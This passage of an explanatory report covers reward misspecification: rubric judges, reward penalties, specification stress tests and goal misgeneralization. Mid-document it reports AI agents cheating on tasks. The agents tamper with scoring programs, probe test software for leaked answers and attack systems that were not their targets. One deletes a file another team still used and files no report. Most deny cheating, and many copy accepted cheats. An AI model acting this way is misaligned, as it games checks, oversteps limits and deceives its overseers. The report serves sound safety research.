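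A developer can measure a judging model's errors before training by comparing its decisions with a better judge's on the untrained model's answers. Mahmoud's group did this and found that GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in 10.3 per cent of its decisions on medical criteria. This gave little indication that 65 per cent of the criteria newly accepted during training would be wrongly credited. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since newly accepted criteria would include unusually many errors even without training. But the share of errors among them also rose as training continued, which the earlier check could not have predicted.

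### Rubrics that mostly reward presence

The strong judging model did not make up for criteria missing from the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare medical answers from before and after training with that model as the judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of the questions when using the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent when judging overall quality without a rubric.

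| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

One possible reason is the way the rubrics weighted their criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics by what they required. The first group, which an answer could meet by containing something such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, had 90.2 per cent of the weight. The second group, which required the judge to verify a claim or required something to be absent, had 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent in the first group and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent in the second. Multiplied by the groups' weights, the rise adds about 13.4 points to the average score and the fall subtracts about 0.2. The answers also became longer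 and contained more claims, including more false ones.

A completeness review could therefore make these rubrics worse, because a reviewer who asks "What else should a good answer mention?" will add more presence criteria. The reviewer should also ask what a bad answer might contain, though Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this list is much harder to write, because an answer can be misleading, bloated or slightly false in so many ways. A criterion for length is easy to add, but one for false claims needs a judge that can recognize them.

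Before training, a developer can check the total weight in each group. They can also test the effect of padding by adding three paragraphs of loosely related facts and a false statement to a good answer and seeing whether its score goes up.

The panel consisted of language models, which may share weaknesses with the judging models, although they agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other. Mahmoud and colleagues did only one training run per set-up and did not test whether rubrics that gave errors more weight would have prevented the decline.

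### Pricing unfinished attempts and missing reasoning

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics to train models that act through tools such as web search and file access. Its reward explicitly scores two cases that a designer could easily leave out. An attempt that runs out of tokens before the model finishes gets −0.5, whatever it contains. A finished attempt loses 0.6 if the model wrote no reasoning before its final response, because a model might otherwise skip reasoning as a shortcut to satisfying the safety criteria.

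The rubric score is usually 2p − 1, with exceptions for a few strict criteria. Here p is the weighted share of criteria that a finished attempt meets, so the score runs from −1 to 1. A reviewer can then put the cases in order.

| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Meets all criteria, with reasoning | 1 |
| Meets all criteria, without reasoning | 0.4 |
| Meets half the criteria, with reasoning | 0 |
| Runs out of tokens | −0.5 |
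| Meets half the criteria, without reasoning | −0.6 |
| Meets no criteria, with reasoning | −1 |

Skipping the reasoning lowers the reward as much as failing 30 per cent of the criteria, so it raises the total only if it lets the model meet more than an additional 30 per cent. A model gets a higher reward for running out of tokens than for finishing with less than a quarter of the criteria met, so one that often does that badly would gain by writing until it reached the limit. Loye and colleagues do not report that this happened. A designer could rule it out by setting the value for unfinished attempts below −1.6, normally the lowest total reward for a finished attempt (−1 for meeting no criteria, less 0.6 for missing reasoning). But the model might then rush tasks that need many steps.

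Training with RUBAS reduced one model's average risk score on four safety benchmarks from 52.7 to 15.9 per cent, while its score on ordinary tool use fell from 83.7 to 79.5. The experiments do not show how much the two penalties contributed, because Loye and colleagues never trained without them. A simpler reward, based on a single safe-or-unsafe judgement, also gave −0.5 for unfinished attempts, and another model trained with it stopped making usable tool calls.

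They did remove the rubric's four parts one at a time, which measures what happens when a designer leaves an outcome out.

| Part removed from the reward | Change in safety score | Change in tool-use score |
|---|---|---|
| Safe final responses | −12.0 | Almost none |
| Safe choice of tools | −5.7 | Almost none |
| Safe and correct inputs to tools | +6.2 | −3.8 |
| Helpfulness | Slight rise | −2.1 |

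Removing the criteria for tool inputs raised the model's safety benchmark scores but made it worse at its tasks. A team that looked only at safety scores would have mistaken the omission for an improvement.

GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics, and Loye and colleagues compared a sample of 200 with versions people had revised. The revised rubrics were generally stricter, which Loye and colleagues take as a sign that people mainly corrected criteria that were too lenient or vague. Teams that use language models to write rubrics in bulk could revise a similar sample to find out how lenient the rest are.

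### Disagreement between models as a sign of gaps

Developers also write long documents, called model specifications, that describe how a model should behave. During training, developers can take rubrics from these documents or give them to a judging model as instructions, so a gap in a specification can affect many tasks at once. The principles are written in ordinary language, which makes them difficult to test with a solver.

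*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a way to test model specifications by experiment. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to put one value ahead of another, and collected responses from twelve frontier models. For example, a specification might tell a model to respect users' choices and to protect their health. If a user who hasn't trained asks for a plan to run a marathon in three weeks, one model might write the plan and another might refuse, and one of the two principles could justify either response.

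Models violated their specifications 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where the twelve models disagreed strongly. The researchers found contradictory principles, ambiguous wording, and guidance too coarse to separate better responses from worse ones. They recommend that developers first clarify the specification for the scenarios that cause the most disagreement.

The method gives reviewers a short list of places to look for gaps they haven't thought of. It needs trained models, so a developer can use it before later training runs but not before the first. Models can also disagree for reasons other than a gap in the specification, since they come from companies with different specifications and training methods. And if all the models respond in the same bad way to a case that the specification omits, the method will miss it. The rubrics in Mahmoud's study might have had this problem, because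 several models trained on them could all have learned to write long answers.

### Cheating rates on the same scenarios

The harm a flawed task does depends partly on the model. The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It runs every model through the same 25 scenarios, which cover 11 environments, and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

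Results published in December 2026 range from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates also vary between models from the same company. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, two of Google's newer models.

Other tests found a narrower range of cheating rates. The UK AI Security Institute gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic a set of cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated at least once. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit it when asked. The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not their targets and probed the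 testing software for leaked answers. The institute thinks cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, not only on how capable it is.

How often a model cheats can also depend on what it has seen. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six frontier models, with 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33 per cent cheated, compared with 94 per cent of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Labelling the cheat as rejected offered little protection, since most agents still copied it. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70 per cent among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent among those that had seen an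 empty record. A reviewer of tasks for teams of agents therefore has to check the shared record as well as the tests.

A low cheating rate is a bigger problem during training than when people use the model. If a model cheats in 0.8 per cent of attempts at flawed tasks, it will cheat about eight times in 1,000 attempts. If the grader gives those attempts full reward, training makes the model more likely to cheat again.

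## Why a specification that passes can still be exploited

Training makes an agent trigger a flaw in its reward function more often if doing so earns reward, whereas a rare bug in flight software stays rare. A review that is good enough for control software may therefore not be good enough for a reward function.

### A programmer guesses and an optimiser searches

A programmer who finds a gap in a specification usually tries to work out what the customer wanted. Nobody writing the warehouse robot's software by hand would make it wave its gripper at a light beam all day, even if the specification allowed it. Programmers can guess wrong, as they did about spacecraft hardware, but they are trying to serve the customer's purpose. Dharna and colleagues similarly contrast human game players, who respect many constraints that nobody wrote down, with agents, which are bound only by the constraints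 that the designers implemented.

Training tries far more behaviours than a person would. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 triggers a flaw by chance. Someone who watches 100 attempts has a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing it. A training run of a million attempts will trigger it about ten times, and the chance that it never does is less than one in 20,000.

When designers fix one flaw, agents can find another to exploit. In a set of StarCraft II battles, agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some enemies' shields grow back, so the agents let them recover and then damaged them again. After the designers patched this, the agents found a way to break the simulator. Asking how often an agent can collect each reward would probably have revealed the first exploit, since regrowing shields are part of the game's rules, but it would not have revealed a fault in the simulator.

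A flaw can also stay hidden until someone uses a better training method. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment on Half-Cheetah, a widely studied simulated runner. Improved optimisation produced a cartwheeling runner that scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator.

Language models can learn to exploit a specification even though they have read a great deal about what people want. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes training one, gpt-oss-20b, on tasks that rewarded cheating. Its cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent on a separate set of coding problems with incorrect tests, which a correct solution fails.

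*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains how this can happen while the training curve looks healthy. If a grader accepts both correct answers and cheats, the average reward depends only on their total:

p = p_G + p_H

where p_G is the share of correct answers and p_H the share of cheats. If correct answers fall from 40 to 35 per cent and cheats rise from 5 to 45 per cent, the average reward rises from 0.45 to 0.80. The coding environments in *SimHack* (2026) deliberately have this flaw. A program earns 0.5 if it compiles and 3 if it passes either the real tests or a faulty check. A cheat that compiles therefore earns 3.5, the same as a correct program.

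Even without training, more search can make results worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines systems that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score from an imperfect reward model. As the number of answers increased, true quality first rose and then fell in some cases, and fell from the start in others.

Agents do not exploit every flaw. Skalse and colleagues cite a study in which researchers deliberately built imperfect rewards for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five. About one in ten of the rewards that Eureka wrote for robot hands led to reward hacking.

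The reply to the search argument is that a more thorough search makes each flaw more harmful, so finding one beforehand is more useful. Both arguments can be right, as a calculation shows. Suppose a reward has ten flaws, a review removes six, and training is equally likely to exploit each of the remaining four, independently of the others.

| Chance that training exploits each flaw | Chance of at least one exploit, no review | Chance of at least one exploit, after review | Exploits prevented, on average |
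|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 4% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 65% | 34% | 0.6 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 94% | 3 |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 99.99% | 5.4 |

With a strong optimiser, the review hardly changes the chance that something goes wrong, but it prevents more than five exploits. If designers can watch the agent, fix each exploit and train again, the last column matters more, because it shows roughly how many repeated runs they avoid. If the first exploit could injure someone, the third column matters more, and a review that misses four flaws is not enough. Removing six of ten flaws is optimistic, given the detection rates in experiments on requirements inspections.

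### The unhackability theorem

Skalse and colleagues asked whether a designer could ever write an imperfect reward that is completely safe to optimise. They call the written reward a proxy for the true one. Let J₁(π) be a policy's expected return under the true reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

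A specified reward and the true reward form a hackable pair if switching from one policy to another can raise the specified score while making the real result worse. If no two policies allow this, the pair is unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward function unhackable if no change of policy can raise expected return under one while lowering it under the other. Its main theorem covers the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, in any environment with finitely many states and actions. Over that set, the pair is unhackable only if one of the functions gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies in the same order. A proxy that simplifies the true reward in any useful way is therefore hackable.

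Suppose the warehouse robot earns 2 per parcel with no time penalty, and its managers would deduct 0.5 for each parcel that arrives with its label face down. The written reward omits this deduction.

| Policy | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers 20 parcels, labels up | 40 | 40 |
| Delivers 20 parcels, labels down | 40 | 30 |
| Stands still | 0 | 0 |
| Labels up in 90% of episodes, stands still in the rest | 36 | 36 |

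The written reward ties the first two policies but doesn't reverse the true order of any of the first three. The fourth policy creates a reversal because it earns more than the labels-down policy under the true reward (36 to 30) but less under the written one (36 to 40). Whenever the written reward ties two policies that the true reward separates, mixing the better one with a little of something worse can produce a reversal. A reversal can also happen without randomness. If turning labels up slowed the robot to 16 deliveries, it would earn 32 under both rewards, which is more than the labels-down policy's true reward of 30 but less than its written reward of 40.

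The general proof relies on visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by its visit count. If a designer can adjust the visit counts slightly in every direction, then some adjustment raises the return under one reward function and lowers it under the other, unless the two functions rank policies the same way or one of them is constant.

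The result still holds if we consider only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets leave room for small changes to a policy in every direction.

The exception is a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones. For such a set, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from their statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. If they do, any reward function that isn't constant ranks the policies either in order along the line or in reverse, so two rewards that disagree must be hackable.

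This exception guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but a designer may not have written it. Skalse and colleagues show how easy it is to miss with the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A reward that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Their rule of thumb is that a designer can leave out details if, taken together, they matter less than any single detail the reward includes. A reviewer could apply the rule to the warehouse robot by comparing the loss from 20 upside-down labels, which is 10, with the reward for one delivery, which is 2.

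The theorem rules out a checklist that certifies imperfect rewards as safe for every policy. But its definition of hackability treats a slightly misplaced label the same as a robot that waves at a sensor and delivers nothing. In the label example, a policy that maximises the written reward still achieves at least 30 of the possible 40. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also counts policies that score low but produce excellent results, which training is unlikely to find; their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

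A less strict definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues, compares the proxy's best policy with a reference policy that people already have. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it as

J₁(best policy under the proxy) < J₁(reference policy)

and applies it only to proxies that correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Suppose the reference is an older robot whose deliveries are worth 25. The reward that ignores labels passes, because its best policies are worth at least 30. Paying for interruptions of the light beam fails, because its best policy delivers nothing. Moving the beam behind a fence could turn that failure into a pass, although the reward would still be hackable in the strict sense.

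Even a perfect reward can be exploited if the agent trains in an imperfect simulator. "Imperfect World Models are Exploitable" applies the same definition to two models of how an environment behaves, and finds that reversals are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. In this setting, restricting the set to finitely many policies doesn't guarantee that reversals can be avoided. The paper derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed form of the guarantee holds, so designers may be able to trust a slightly wrong simulator more for short tasks than for long ones.

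### How contracts cope with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function with a complete contingent contract, which would state what a worker earns for every action in every situation. Economists and lawyers consider such contracts usually impossible to write. The parties cannot imagine every situation, writing down the ones they can imagine costs money, and a court cannot verify some of the facts that matter. The parties also sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later.

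Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that reward misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Their main example is a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward does not cover vases. A person whose contract pays only for moving boxes would walk round it, because rules outside the contract add terms that nobody wrote into it. A court might make her pay for the vase, her employer might fire her, and she would probably feel ashamed.

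This argument implies a limit on what a review can achieve, but it does not show that reviewing is pointless. Companies still pay lawyers to look for gaps in contracts, and they can concentrate on the expensive gaps because courts and business customs fill many of the others. Nothing similar fills the gaps in a reward during training, so its designer has more reason to look for them.

Contract theory also addresses outcomes that a designer cannot measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of teachers, who may neglect creative problem-solving to prepare students for tests if their pay depends on test scores. A fixed salary can work better because it does not favor the measurable task over the other. If the warehouse had no way to detect broken parcels, its designers could stop rewarding deliveries after the twentieth. Rough and normal handling would then earn the same reward, so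 the robot might still be rough, but the reward would no longer encourage it to be.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose filling the courts' role by building AI that can predict which actions a community would consider wrong and count that against them. Developers now try something related with language models. "It's Just a Small Weapon" tested models trained to follow a written constitution, a document describing the character they should have. After training on tasks that rewarded cheating, these models still learned to cheat on coding problems. Mixing questions about the constitution into about a quarter of each training step did not reduce the cheating. On text tasks unlike the training ones, the constitution-trained models cheated about half as often as the model without character training. The norms seem to have helped where the flawed reward had not directly trained against them.

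### Treating the written reward as evidence

Another way to handle gaps is to have the agent doubt its reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

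Here V is the true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to infer from the written reward which true rewards the designer might have meant.

Suppose the warehouse floor was always dry in training, and the robot now meets a puddle on the shortest route. The written reward has no term for puddles. On a dry floor, true rewards of −5, 0 and +5 for crossing a puddle would all have led to the same behaviour, so if the robot considered them equally likely beforehand, it still does. Their average is 0, so a robot that planned by the average would drive through the puddle. The method instead plans for the worst plausible reward, −5, so the robot goes round.

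Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small grid maps called Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test maps also had 5 per cent lava, which the written reward did not penalise. Robots using the method reliably avoided the lava when they received a separate signal for each kind of terrain. The task was much harder for all methods when a program first had to classify the terrain as dirt, grass or target, since it could mistake lava for the target. The researchers picked the written rewards at random or by hand, so the experiment did not test the mistakes that real designers make.

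The method has other limits. A cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a pot of gold. The experiments used only rewards that are weighted sums of features, and the calculation requires solving a planning problem repeatedly.

The method's most important limit for a reviewer is that it assumes the written reward works in the training environment. If the robot can reach the light beam during training, the written reward already produces the wrong behaviour there, and the method would treat waving as evidence of what the designers wanted. The method protects against situations missing from training, so a review still has to find the flaws that are present in training. The method also needs an accurate record of what the training environment included, which a completeness review could supply.

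Later work either makes rewards easier to design or defines more precisely which errors the agent should guard against. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines these as separate pieces of evidence about the true reward. It reports that this took designers less work and gave better results than writing one reward for all the environments. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* builds on this idea by searching for environments likely to expose a fault. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes that the true reward could be any function with a given correlation to the written one, and trains the agent for the worst of these. In five environments, its policies had better worst-case results than an earlier method. But somebody has to choose the correlation,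 and a designer who has overlooked a flaw is likely to set it too high.

### A wrong goal from a correct reward

The faults so far have been in the reward or the environment model, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that is right in every case. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those in which it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. Both "go to the line" and "go to the yellow thing" had earned full reward throughout training, so the agent could not learn from the reward which one its designers meant.

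In another experiment, an agent played CoinRun, a game where it earned a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

An episode that ends too soon can have the same effect. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained agents to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around. In 200-step episodes, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. The reward was the same in each case, so a reviewer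 would have had to ask which situations the time limit kept the agent from seeing.

Predicting which goal an agent will learn is harder. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects in 276 combinations. The agents chose fairly consistently, and a single score for each object predicted which of two an agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco's group found in their maze. Goals from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal, so reviewing only the second task would not show what the agent would pursue.

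Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts agents' choices from their training history with good accuracy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead changes the training objective. Training usually maximises average reward. If the coin moves in 2 per cent of levels, an agent that always runs right and misses every moved coin still averages 9.8 out of 10. Minimax regret training minimises the largest loss on any level, and that agent loses all 10 points on a level with a moved coin. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training maximises average reward, but not under minimax regret. Current regret-based training methods were more robust in its grid worlds, although they did not always find the policy the theory calls for.

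The evidence from language models is less direct. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes an experiment in which a model solved coding problems under a prompt that encouraged cheating. The researchers kept 146 solutions that did not cheat and trained models on them without the prompt. Afterwards, GPT-4o cheated more often, while GPT-4.1, which had cheated often before training, cheated less. About a third of the written reasoning included an intention to pass the tests, so the models may have learned from the reasoning as well as the answers. The models were trained on examples rather than rewards, but a grader that checks only final answers would have approved all 146 solutions.

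Grading each step of the reasoning might help, but the review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics. That evidence does not show that step-by-step grading can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

### Which failures a better specification could fix

To tell a bad reward from a badly learned goal, Langosco and colleagues suggest running the agent in the new situation and computing its reward there. If the behaviour is wrong but the reward is high, the reward is misspecified. If the reward is low even though the agent is clearly capable of the task, the agent has learned the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can happen in one system. Correcting the reward may therefore still leave the agent with the wrong goal.

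| Failure | Warehouse example | What could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward pays for the wrong thing | The robot waves its gripper at the light beam | A better reward or sensor |
| Training leaves out a situation that matters | The robot drives through its first puddle | Puddles in training and a penalty for crossing them, or a cautious agent |
| Two goals earn the same reward in training | Parcels always sit on red shelves, and the robot learns to visit red shelves | More varied training, with the same reward |
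| The simulator is wrong | The robot learns a grip that works only in simulation | A better simulator or tests on a real robot |
| A goal persists from earlier training | A robot first trained to collect empty boxes still collects them | Changes to the earlier training, or further training and tests |

A review can catch the first three if it covers the whole task specification and not just the reward formula. For the red shelves, a reviewer can list what is always true when the robot earns a reward, then vary each item. The researchers who had always alternated food and poison fixed their setup this way, by randomising the order. But the list could go on indefinitely. Every parcel in training might also be brown, sit below shoulder height and arrive under the same lights, and a reviewer cannot tell from the specification which of these the robot will learn to rely on.
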